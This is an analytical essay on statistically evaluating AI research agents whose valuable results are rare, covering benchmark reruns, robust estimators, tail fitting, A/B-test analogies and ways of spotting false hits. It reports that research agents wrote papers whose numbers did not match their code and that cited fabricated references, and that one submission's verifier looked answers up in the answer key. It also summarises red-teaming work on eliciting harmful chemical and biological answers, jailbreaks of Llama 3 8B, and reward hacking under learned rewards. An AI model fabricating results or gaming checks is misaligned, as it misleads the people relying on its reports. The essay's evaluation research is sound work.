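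Reruns do show whether an agent solved a problem by luck. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 once each in the benchmark run, then succeeded in all eight further attempts at them, and all of them cost less than $300. Each of the other models failed its one attempt at each problem. Combining GPT-6 Astra's attempts with one rival's gives seven attempts at problem 74 and five at problem 126, with one failure on each. If the two models were equally good at both problems, the chance that both failures would be the rival's is 1/7 × 1/5, or about 3 per cent. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison covers only problems that GPT-6 Astra had already solved once. The result is still moderate evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than each rival at these two problems, but it is weak evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra would be ahead on new ones.

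The 172 failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only about three attempts per conjecture. An agent with a one in three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be able to solve some of the 56 conjectures.

A second proof of a theorem is usually worth much less than the first, which also lowers the value of reruns. Reruns can still produce new arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom's initial view is that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The additional attempts therefore cost about $200,000 and solved three more conjectures, at about $67,000 each.

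### Problems solved since August

Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The solved fraction, a quarter, is not any agent's hit rate, because it includes everyone's solutions and nobody knows how many attempts they took.

The solutions also make later comparisons harder. If the solved problems are dropped, to be fair to models that have not seen the solutions in training, only 51 remain. This would remove all five of GPT-6 Astra's successes, so it would score zero, the same as the models it beat. The remaining problems are also probably harder on average, which lowers hit rates and raises the number of attempts needed. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October had seen the solutions in training, because their training data ended in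 June or earlier.

### Running the same problems for both agents

An evaluator can often save attempts by giving both agents the same problems, as *FrontierMath Erdős* does. Problems that both solve, or that neither solves, then drop out of the comparison. The saving depends on how much the agents' successes overlap. For hit rates of 1 and 2 per cent:

| Problems the weaker agent solves | Problems needed |
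|---|---|
| The stronger agent solves all of them | 780 |
| The stronger agent solves half of them | 1,570 |
| The stronger agent solves them no more often than other problems | 2,300 |

In the best case, the comparison costs about $470,000 for both agents, a third of the earlier figure. The overlap may well be large for models with similar training, but an evaluator can't know its size before the test. The benchmark run doesn't help estimate it, because four of the five models solved nothing.

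Giving both agents the same problems also reduces the trouble with heavy tails. If both prove the same famous conjecture, its value, however large, cancels out of the difference between their scores. If only one proves it, that problem can still decide the comparison.

### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator can stop a test as soon as the results favour one answer strongly enough. Suppose the question is whether an agent's hit rate is 1 or 2 per cent. Under Abraham Wald's sequential test, the evaluator starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each hit, and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after each failure. Each factor is the chance of that outcome at a 2 per cent hit rate divided by its chance at 1 per cent. The evaluator concludes that the rate is 2 per cent if the score reaches 16, and 1 per cent if it falls to 0.21. Five hits in the first 70 attempts would end the test, and so would 154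 failures in a row at the start. The test takes roughly 450 to 550 attempts on average, compared with about 790 for a fixed-length test with similar error rates.

The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule in advance. Applying an ordinary significance test ten times as the data come in, and stopping as soon as it shows a significant difference, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent. Stopping at the first hit also distorts the estimated hit rate. If the true rate is 1 per cent and the evaluator reports 1 divided by the number of attempts it took, the reported rate averages 4.7 per cent, because an early hit gives a rate far above the true one. If the evaluator instead stops at the tenth hit and divides nine by the number of attempts that preceded it, the reported rate is correct on average.

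Stopping individual attempts early would also save money, since all 66 of GPT-6 Astra's failures in the benchmark run used the full budget, but it would lose some hits. Ten of its successes across all attempts cost less than $300, and a $200 limit would have lost four of them, or 40 per cent, while saving a third of the cost per attempt. The real loss could be smaller, because an agent that knew it had only $200 might have worked faster.

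### Choosing easier problems

Raising the hit rate reduces the number of attempts needed the most. At rates of 30 and 60 per cent, an evaluator can detect a twofold difference with about 40 attempts per agent. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, used ten problems that already had solutions of at most 12 pages. ProofCouncil, which runs GPT-6 Astra in a more elaborate set-up, solved nine, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Two equally good systems would score nine and none by chance in about one in 250 tests, so ten problems are enough to separate the best system from the worst, but not ProofCouncil from GPT-6 Astra alone.

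Easier problems measure a different ability, though. A system could go from solving zero problems with short solutions to solving nine and still have a hit rate close to zero on famous conjectures.

It is also hard to tell which problems are easier for an AI. Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that since May 2026 AI systems have solved problems in the top 300 at a pace that depends little on rank, though developers may have put more effort into the most famous ones. Replacing very famous problems with slightly less famous ones may therefore not raise the hit rate. Pilot runs with a separate agent are a better guide to difficulty. If the evaluator instead picks problems by how the agents being compared did on them, the choice will favour whichever agent was lucky.

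## Estimating rare large payoffs from few attempts

Few evaluators can run 2,300 attempts per agent. Several statistical methods can get more information from a smaller sample, but each assumes something about results the sample doesn't contain.

### Robust averages

One extreme payoff can move an ordinary average a long way, but the median-of-means estimator limits this effect. The evaluator divides the attempts into k groups of m, averages each group, and takes the median of the k averages, so one extreme payoff distorts only one group's average. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove that the probability of an error greater than 2σ/√m is at most e^(−k/8), where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The only assumption is that σ is finite.

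Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, compresses large values instead of grouping them. His estimate of the mean is the number θ that solves

Σ ψ(s × (X_i − θ)) = 0

where X_i are the payoffs and s is a scale. If ψ(x) were simply x, θ would be the ordinary average. Catoni uses ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and its mirror image for negative x. This is close to x when x is small but grows only logarithmically when x is large. A suitable s depends on the variance, and an evaluator who wants to state a margin of error needs to know an upper limit on the variance or something equivalent.

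The table gives each method's error bound, as a multiple of σ/√n, for large samples from any distribution with finite variance.

| Confidence | Ordinary average | Median-of-means | Catoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 14.9 | 3.9 |

Robust averages therefore help most when an evaluator needs to be very sure, for example when they are comparing many agents and want every comparison to be right.

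These guarantees are much less useful when value comes from rare hits. Agent B, from the earlier comparison, has a 2 per cent chance of a success worth 100, so its mean payoff is 2. In 500 attempts it gets about ten successes. If the evaluator splits the attempts into 25 groups of 20, about two thirds of the groups contain no success, and the median of the group averages is zero 96 per cent of the time. The guarantee still holds, because B's payoffs have a standard deviation of 14, which allows an error of up to 6.3, about three times the mean.

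Catoni's estimator does better here, giving about 1.95 for ten successes in 500 attempts. But if one of those successes is scored at 10,000, the ordinary average rises from 2 to 21.8, while Catoni's estimate, still set for a σ of 14, rises only to 4.9. The lower figure is closer to the truth if the 10,000 was a scoring error, but if it was real, the estimator has discounted most of what the evaluator was looking for. Trimming, which drops the most extreme results before averaging, can discount even more. Dropping the top 2 per cent of B's results typically removes every success.

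Robust methods also can't speed up the slow convergence caused by infinite variance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that median-of-means still works when the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, and *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) extends Catoni's estimator to that case. Over n attempts, the error still shrinks only about as fast as n^−(1−1/α), as it does for the ordinary average, and no estimator can do better for every such distribution. The proof compares an agent that rarely earns a large amount with one that loses the same amount equally rarely. If the event has a 0.37 per cent chance per attempt, 16 per cent of 500-attempt samples don't contain it, and no formula can tell the two agents apart in those samples because both records are all zeros.

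### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory uses the largest results to estimate how the tail continues. For most standard distributions, results above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) ≈ p_u × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ), for x above u

Here p_u is the share of attempts above the threshold, β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. For a power law, ξ is 1/α. As ξ approaches 0, the tail becomes exponential, and a negative ξ means payoffs have an upper limit. The method assumes that the threshold is high enough for the formula to hold and that the same curve continues beyond the data.

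Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 attempts pay more than $10,000, the largest pays $350,000, and the best fit has ξ = 0.8 and β = $15,000. For a payoff above $1 million, the bracket is 1 + 0.8 × 990,000/15,000 = 53.8. Raising it to the power −1.25 gives 0.0069, and multiplying by the 3 per cent above the threshold gives 0.0002. The evaluator would expect such a payoff about once in 4,900 attempts, although the agent has never produced one.

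That forecast is very uncertain. With 30 results above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.33. With the same β, a payoff above $1 million would come once in 39,000 attempts if ξ were 0.5, and once in 1,700 if ξ were 1.1. The mean is even less certain. Payoffs above the threshold add about $1,200 per attempt to the mean if ξ is 0.5, about $2,550 if it is 0.8, and an infinite amount if it is 1 or more. A lower threshold would provide more data but make the formula less accurate.

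Statisticians have also used this approach to improve ordinary comparisons. *A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) models the smallest and largest observations with extreme value theory and treats the average of the rest as normal. *Scalable Semiparametric Inference for the Means of Heavy-tailed Distributions* (Lopes, Taddy and Gardner, 2019) fits a separate model to the tail, adds prior information about it, and applies the method to experiments on hundreds of millions of eBay users. Both methods keep the extreme values in the estimate. But fitting a tail requires payoffs that vary in size, so it doesn't work on a benchmark like *FrontierMath Erdős*, where an attempt either resolves a conjecture or doesn't.

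### A test on rare model behaviours

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested whether a small sample can predict much rarer events. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts meant to elicit instructions for making it. They then calculated, for each prompt, the probability p that the model under test would give a particular harmful answer, which gave a graded score even to prompts the model would almost always refuse.

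They took 100 to 1,000 prompts and converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p). They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored higher, and extended it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. Using a straight line amounts to assuming ξ is 0 for the converted scores.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The 28 per cent of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed badly, by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per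 cent for the normal curve.

In one experiment, which resembles choosing between two research agents, Jones and colleagues forecast whether a fixed budget would find a more effective prompt if spent on Claude 3.5 Haiku or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. Their forecasts, based on 100 to 1,000 prompts by each model, were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

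These conditions were more favourable than those an evaluator of research agents usually faces. The small and large samples came from the same source, and the forecasts went at most about a thousandfold beyond the data. Jones and colleagues could also calculate the probability of a harmful answer because they knew the answer, but nobody can calculate the probability of a proof that hasn't been found.

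### Breakthroughs from a different process

The main objection to fitting a tail is that a breakthrough may come from a different process than good ordinary results. Suppose an agent looks for ways to speed up a program. The values of its ordinary improvements are exponentially distributed with a mean of $1,000, but one attempt in 5,000 finds a new algorithm worth $10 million. New algorithms contribute $2,000 per attempt on average, twice as much as everything else. A campaign of 1,000 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of finding no new algorithm, and a tail fitted to the results of such a campaign would make a $10 million payoff look practically impossible.

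Extreme value theory still applies to this agent, but the relevant tail starts above the ordinary improvements, so the evaluator would need to see several new algorithms before fitting the tail. Jones and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

An evaluator can check the method on past campaigns by fitting the tail of the payoff distribution without the largest hits, then testing whether the fit predicts them. If large hits are mostly bigger versions of small ones, as when an agent speeds up code through many similar changes, the forecast may be accurate. But passing this check doesn't show that the method can predict the first breakthrough of a new kind. Probably no one could have forecast the unit distance result from the minor Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026.

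### Extrapolating over attempts

Another way to save attempts is to try each problem a few times and predict how many problems the agent would solve with many more tries. Two research teams had found a regular pattern in such data. If S is the average share of problems solved after k attempts each, then

−log S ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the problems. When most problems are solved, −log S is close to the share still unsolved, so that share falls as a power law.

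Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is surprising, because if each attempt has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance of k failures in a row falls exponentially as k grows. They confirmed this exponential fall for individual problems, using data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get models to answer.

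The power law comes from differences in p between problems. The model soon solves the problems with a high p, leaving those with a very small p. The table compares two sets of problems, each with an average success rate of 5 per cent.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if p is always 5% | Unsolved if p is spread evenly from 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9.9% |
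| 1,000 | practically none | 1.0% |

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). In the last column the density is constant, so b is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. The result also explains why attackers broke through Llama 3 8B's refusals faster than any power law predicts. None of the requests had a very small p, and all of them succeeded within the budget.

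An evaluator can therefore estimate the distribution of p from a few attempts per problem and calculate the rest of the curve. The estimate also uses the number of problems with no successes, which shows how much of the distribution lies too close to zero to measure. On artificial data with a known b, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line directly to the curve, and it could match that fit's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computing.

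The savings depend on assuming a particular shape for the distribution near zero, where there are no data. GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts on 56 conjectures without resolving any. If it had a 1 per cent chance of success on every attempt, it would still get this result 18 per cent of the time, and another 100 attempts on each conjecture would resolve about 35 of them. If its chance was zero, those extra attempts would resolve none. We can't tell from the existing attempts which is closer to the truth. Even a correct forecast of the number of solutions wouldn't measure how valuable they are.

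### Pooling across agents and problems

An evaluator who has tested other agents has some information about a new one. A hierarchical model treats each agent's hit rate as a draw from a distribution shared by all agents. It estimates that distribution from all their records and uses it as the prior, or starting estimate, for each one. The weighting of venture capital firms' records by N/(N + 27.5) works the same way.

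For example, suppose that hit rates on similar problems average 1.5 per cent across agents, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. A beta prior with this mean and standard deviation is equivalent to about 100 earlier attempts with 1.5 hits. An agent with 2 hits in 68 attempts then gets an estimate of 3.5/168, or 2.1 per cent, instead of 2.9 per cent. An agent with no hits in 68 attempts gets 0.9 per cent instead of zero. An evaluator can also pool across problems, for example by fitting a distribution of p, as Schaeffer and colleagues do.

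Pooling assumes that the new agent comes from the same population as the old ones. If it is much better than they are, the prior pulls its estimate down towards theirs, and the evaluator may miss the improvement. Five agents also provide very little information about how much agents differ, let alone how often an exceptional one appears. Internet companies have far more data for this because they run thousands of experiments a year.

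### Many small tests or a few large ones

These companies evaluate product changes with A/B tests, which show the new version to some users and the old version to others. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) asks whether a company with a limited number of users should test a few ideas on many users each or many ideas on fewer users each. It finds that the answer depends on how heavy-tailed the ideas' true effects are.

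*A/B Testing*, a 2018 draft by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, analyses 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.06 per cent, but the largest was 1.5 per cent, about 24 times the standard deviation. Bing's staff valued a 1 per cent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

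Some of the variation between tests was measurement noise. Azevedo and colleagues used a hierarchical model to separate this noise from the true effects, whose tail exponent they estimated at 1.15. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) report that other researchers have also found heavy tails at Facebook and eBay.

A rough calculation shows why the tail matters. The noise in a test with n users is proportional to 1/√n, so a company that adopts only ideas that clearly stand out from the noise will find effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n. Under a power law, the total value of the effects above that size is proportional to

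n^((α−1)/2)

If α is 3, doubling the users in a small test doubles its value, the same gain as testing twice as many ideas. If α is above 3, doubling the users more than doubles the value, so a few large tests are better than many small ones. If α is 1.15, doubling the users adds only about 5 per cent, because even a small test can detect the few ideas that provide most of the value.

Azevedo and colleagues estimate that a Bing test with 1 million users would capture 75 per cent of the value of one with 20 million, and that spreading the same users over 20 per cent more ideas would raise the total gain by 18.5 per cent. A marketing newsletter, *The inequality of A/B testing*, quotes 17 per cent from a later version of the paper, which also found that the top 2 per cent of ideas produced 75 per cent of past gains. Bing could probably have found the extra ideas with little effort, since in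 some areas it was rejecting about 20 per cent of ideas after preliminary checks that seemed to predict full test results poorly.

Even at Bing, the advice does not apply to every metric. For two measures of long-term use, the estimated tail exponents were about 4, which favours large tests. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against extending their results to very different settings. They removed every test that showed signs of a technical fault, because such faults can produce extreme results that look like a heavy tail.

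### When the advice applies to research agents

The argument for running many small tests also applies to research agents when a small test can reveal a large hit. Si and colleagues' search for better ways to train a language model nearly meets this condition. A short training run can show that an idea greatly improves the result, though the improvement must also hold in larger models.

A cheaper attempt at a proof may stop before it finds one, rather than measure the proof's value less precisely. An evaluator can still try more problems instead of repeating old ones. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra's first pass resolved conjectures much more cheaply than its further attempts did.

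The Bing model also assumes that testing another idea uses no resources except users, that additional ideas are as good as the existing ones, and that the gains from all successful ideas add up. An agent can propose ideas very cheaply, but if each one needs a $5,000 laboratory test, trying more of them soon becomes expensive. Its later ideas may also repeat its earlier ones. A laboratory that needs only one drug gains little from a second that does the same thing.

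The model is less useful for choosing between agents because it assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed. That is reasonable for an average over a million users, but the number of hits in 20 or 50 attempts is far from normally distributed when hits are rare. If an evaluator gave 30 agents 20 attempts each and every agent had a 2 per cent hit rate, about 20 agents would get no hits, and the rest would look better only by luck.

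## Telling real hits from false ones

The calculations so far have counted every recorded hit as real. In practice, a person or a program has to decide which outputs are hits. Some accepted outputs are false hits, meaning they are wrong, trivial or already known. The rarer real hits are, the larger the share of accepted outputs that are false hits.

### The base rate

Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's outputs are hits, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of the hits and 5 per cent of everything else. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 9 of the 10 hits and about 50 of the 990 others, so only about 15 per cent of the accepted outputs are hits. The checker still judges 95 per cent of all outputs correctly, but one that rejected everything would judge 99 per cent correctly.

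If p is the hit rate, a the share of hits that the checker accepts and b the share of other outputs that it accepts, then

share of accepted outputs that are real = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is real by a/b. In the example a/b is 18, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99. Lowering b helps far more than raising a. Accepting every real hit would raise the share of accepted outputs that are real only from 15 to 17 per cent, whereas cutting b from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

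A second checker with the same error rates would raise the share to 77 per cent if the two made their mistakes independently, but two copies of the same model seldom do. The calculation also requires p, which outsiders can't estimate when developers don't disclose their failures.

### The winner's curse

Many outputs get a score instead of a yes or no, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The score contains some error:

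score = value + error

The top-scoring output usually ranks first partly because it is valuable and partly because its score happened to be too high. It therefore tends to be worth less than its score, an effect called the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every score is correct on average. In one of its examples, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, but the highest estimate averages 0.85.

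If value and error are independent and normal, with variances σ_v² and σ_e² and means of zero, the expected value of an output with a given score is

score × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

When true value and scoring error have equal variances, the top score is on average twice the true value of the output that received it. For 1,000 outputs, with both standard deviations equal to 1, the top score averages about 4.6 and that output is worth about 2.3. The most valuable of the 1,000 is worth about 3.2, so choosing by score gets most of the available value, and the main harm is that the user expects too much.

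Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards a prior, as in the formula. An evaluator can also measure the winner again with fresh data, because the error in the new measurement did not affect which candidate won. Remeasuring helps with a program whose speed varies between runs, but not with a wrong proof that a checker accepts every time.

### When error has the heavier tail

Heavy tails can almost remove the winner's curse or make it much worse. If a score is the sum of true value and error, a very high score usually comes from just one of them being very large, which is called the principle of a single big jump. If value has the heavier tail, the large term is probably value, and the top score is close to the truth. If error has the heavier tail, the top score mostly reflects error.

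Thomas and Kwa (2023) prove versions of both results in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, assuming value and error are independent. When the error is heavy-tailed and the value has a light enough tail, the expected value of outputs scoring above t falls back to the average for all outputs as t grows, so a very high threshold gains almost nothing over no selection.

Suppose an agent's changes to a program save 1 per cent of its running time on average, with exponentially distributed savings. One measurement in 200 has a bug that adds between 50 and 500 percentage points to the apparent saving. Among 10 changes there is usually no bug, so the top-scoring change saves about 2.8 per cent on average. Among 1,000 changes there are about five bugs, and one of them almost certainly produces the top score. The top-scoring change then really saves only about 1 per cent on average, the same as a change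 picked at random, while the most effective of the 1,000 saves about 7.5 per cent. A measured saving of 300 per cent would reveal the bug because it is impossible, but a smaller error could be mistaken for a breakthrough.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues (2024) apply the result to language models trained on a learned reward. They prove that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being hardly more useful than before, even with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the proof is a warning about what could happen more than a description of current training.

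Heavy-tailed payoffs therefore help an evaluator only if the errors are smaller than the payoffs. Errors in measured running times are often small enough. But a wrong proof of a famous conjecture looks as valuable as a right one until someone finds the mistake, so the error can be as large as the greatest payoff. The hit rate is also likely to be lower for more famous problems. At a hit rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of the outputs accepted by the checker from the first example would be real hits.

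### Aletheia's 700 problems

Google DeepMind's study of Aletheia, published in January 2026, shows how many apparent hits can pass an agent's own check but be excluded from the final count.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems listed as open | 700 | |
| Answers that came back as potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 94% |
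| Technically correct | 63 | 32% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 21% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 38% |

At most 687 of the 700 answers were unwanted, and at least 187 of those got past Aletheia's verifier. The verifier therefore passed at least 27 per cent of the unwanted answers, compared with 5 per cent in the first example. Nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected, so the number of real solutions among them is unknown.

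Most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the problems' fields. Feng and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of candidates quickly and accepted that some judgments would be wrong. Their grading left 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely.

The experts spent the most time on the last step, checking whether each correct solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant. Before this work, the number of correct answers to the intended question was substantially higher than 13, and it fell further when outside experts saw the solutions. The number of apparently new solutions was once as high as nine. Both numbers fell because of what the experts found in the literature, not because of mistakes in the mathematics.

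Fifty of the 63 correct answers were to unintended questions. Most often, Aletheia had read a technical term in a valid but different sense, because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's website. Those misreadings should be easy to prevent. The error in Problem 75 was harder to catch. Aletheia had correctly solved a non-trivial problem, and the website had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the paper's statement was flawed.

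Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already discovered even these five, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and had not thought them worth publishing.

### What a formal proof settles

A proof checker such as Lean has a false-positive rate (b) close to zero when it checks whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. This almost eliminates the base-rate problem, however rare proofs are. *FrontierMath Erdős* could therefore report two successes with confidence.

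A formal proof may still prove the wrong statement. *Turing Agent* (2026), which describes a system for translating research mathematics into Lean, distinguishes whether a proof is valid from whether it is faithful to the original claim. Lean checks only validity. A perfect proof checker working from Aletheia's misread questions would have accepted all 63 technically correct answers, and 79 per cent of them would have been useless.

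The difficulty also affects important results. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations captured the informal one. OpenAI's October release covered 372 families of results, 42 per cent of which had a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Comparing the statements is much less work than checking the proofs, since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, but it requires someone who knows the field.

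Formal proof can't show that a result is new or important. Requiring it probably also excludes some real hits, because only a tiny part of the mathematical literature is available in Lean.

### Expert referees

When no formal proof exists, specialists usually judge the result. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems this way on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. One system failed to answer one problem, which left 39 submissions.

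Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 to grade them. Each submission had two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it. To separate minor from major errors, a referee asked whether a competent mathematician could fix the problem so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. The editors then gave each submission one verdict:

| Verdict | Submissions |
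|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

Seventeen submissions therefore passed, or 44 per cent. The referees often found that a submission explained routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest one. In the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contained no such theorem. In a problem on random processes, the same model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-specialist would have trouble pinpointing this error.

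Experts don't always agree. To build a test for automatic checkers from these submissions, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded the proofs of one error-prone system and any others on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 of the 39. Some disagreements were small, such as whether a correct proof needed minor revisions or none.

Correctness was also easier to agree on than credit. Three systems solved the problem about paper Möbius bands by closely following a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem, and two of them didn't cite it. The proofs passed because they were correct, but an evaluator who rewarded them for new ideas would have credited the systems with Schwartz's work.

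### AI checkers for proofs

Researchers are building AI checkers so that scarce specialists have less to read. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, argue that such a checker should put keeping real solutions first and rejecting bad ones second. This priority suits rare large hits, because even an unlikely one can be worth checking. For example, if a hit is worth $1 million and an expert's review costs $2,000, any output with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being a real hit is worth reviewing.

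The OSVerify system uses separate components to find errors and to judge them. The first divides a solution into parts and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. The second judges 16 times whether each proposed error is serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the share of "yes" judgments for its worst error, and the system rejects the solution if that score is above a threshold. Checking a specific proposed error turned out to be much easier for a model than judging a whole proof.

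Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on proofs from the First Proof project, with the threshold set so that it rejected at most 5 per cent of the valid ones. Using a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify rejected 58 per cent of the invalid proofs, compared with 36 per cent when the same model voted 16 times on each whole proof. Extra training for the second component raised OSVerify's figure to 62 per cent. If 1 per cent of an agent's proofs were valid, an expert would read on average 100 proofs to find a valid one with no checker, 68 after voting and 40 after the trained version of OSVerify.

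These figures could be too pessimistic, because Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak models to imitate proofs beyond the checker's own ability. But they also chose the threshold on the same proofs they tested on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new proofs.

With a stronger model, OSVerify found mistakes, which experts confirmed, in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked. The main conclusions still held after revision. A user who rejected every paper with an error would have rejected 11 real hits, so the second component has to tell serious errors from minor ones. OSVerify also found a mistake in a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a 50-year-old problem in number theory, that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed.

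A perfect result on a small test leaves b very uncertain. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that rejected every invalid proof in a set of 21 but failed to verify three valid ones. At most 18 were invalid, so by the calculation used earlier for agents with no hits, the checker might still accept about 15 per cent of invalid proofs.

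### Reading a paper and running its code

In experimental work, a false hit can be a well-written paper whose numbers don't come from its experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In their set-up, ResearchArena, three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 papers in total.

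The first check was an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript. It gave the papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.42 on the same scale. But the reviewer could hardly tell good papers from bad ones. It recommended 76 per cent of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52 per cent of those it had rejected. Its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. The human gap is larger partly because the conference used those scores to decide which papers to accept.

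Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers inspect the code and logs as well, and the scores of all three agents fell. They also examined every paper themselves:

| Agent | Paper doesn't match code or results | Contains fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% |

They judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. All three models have since been superseded, so the rates are probably out of date. The ranking by manuscript is still a useful warning, because it put Claude Code above Codex even though Codex's results were much more trustworthy.

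*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, November 2026), a larger study, also found that running the code matters. In it, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. However, they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrected papers disclosed the limitation.

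An AI agent serving as an editor of the journal read the code of three submissions within 15 minutes and found a serious problem in each. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission and found that the benchmark's answers had leaked. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

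A guest editor also used code to test the referees' objections, turning 276 of them into scripts and running these on the stored data. Major objections overturned the main conclusion in only about half of cases (77 of 156). Minor ones did so in a fifth (24 of 120), so dismissing them all would leave some false results standing.

Running code did less to correct the agents' interpretations. In 68 per cent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect existed. Many agents also used the same families of models, so a reviewer could miss the same errors as the author.

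### Peer review of The AI Scientist

Peer review by people who don't know that a machine wrote the paper looks like a fairer test. When Yamada and colleagues sent three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. They gave one of the three scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned.

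One acceptance out of three submissions is weak evidence of a hit. The workshop accepted about two-thirds of its submissions, and the team had hand-picked the three papers it sent. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which was what the workshop's organizers wanted. Yamada and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

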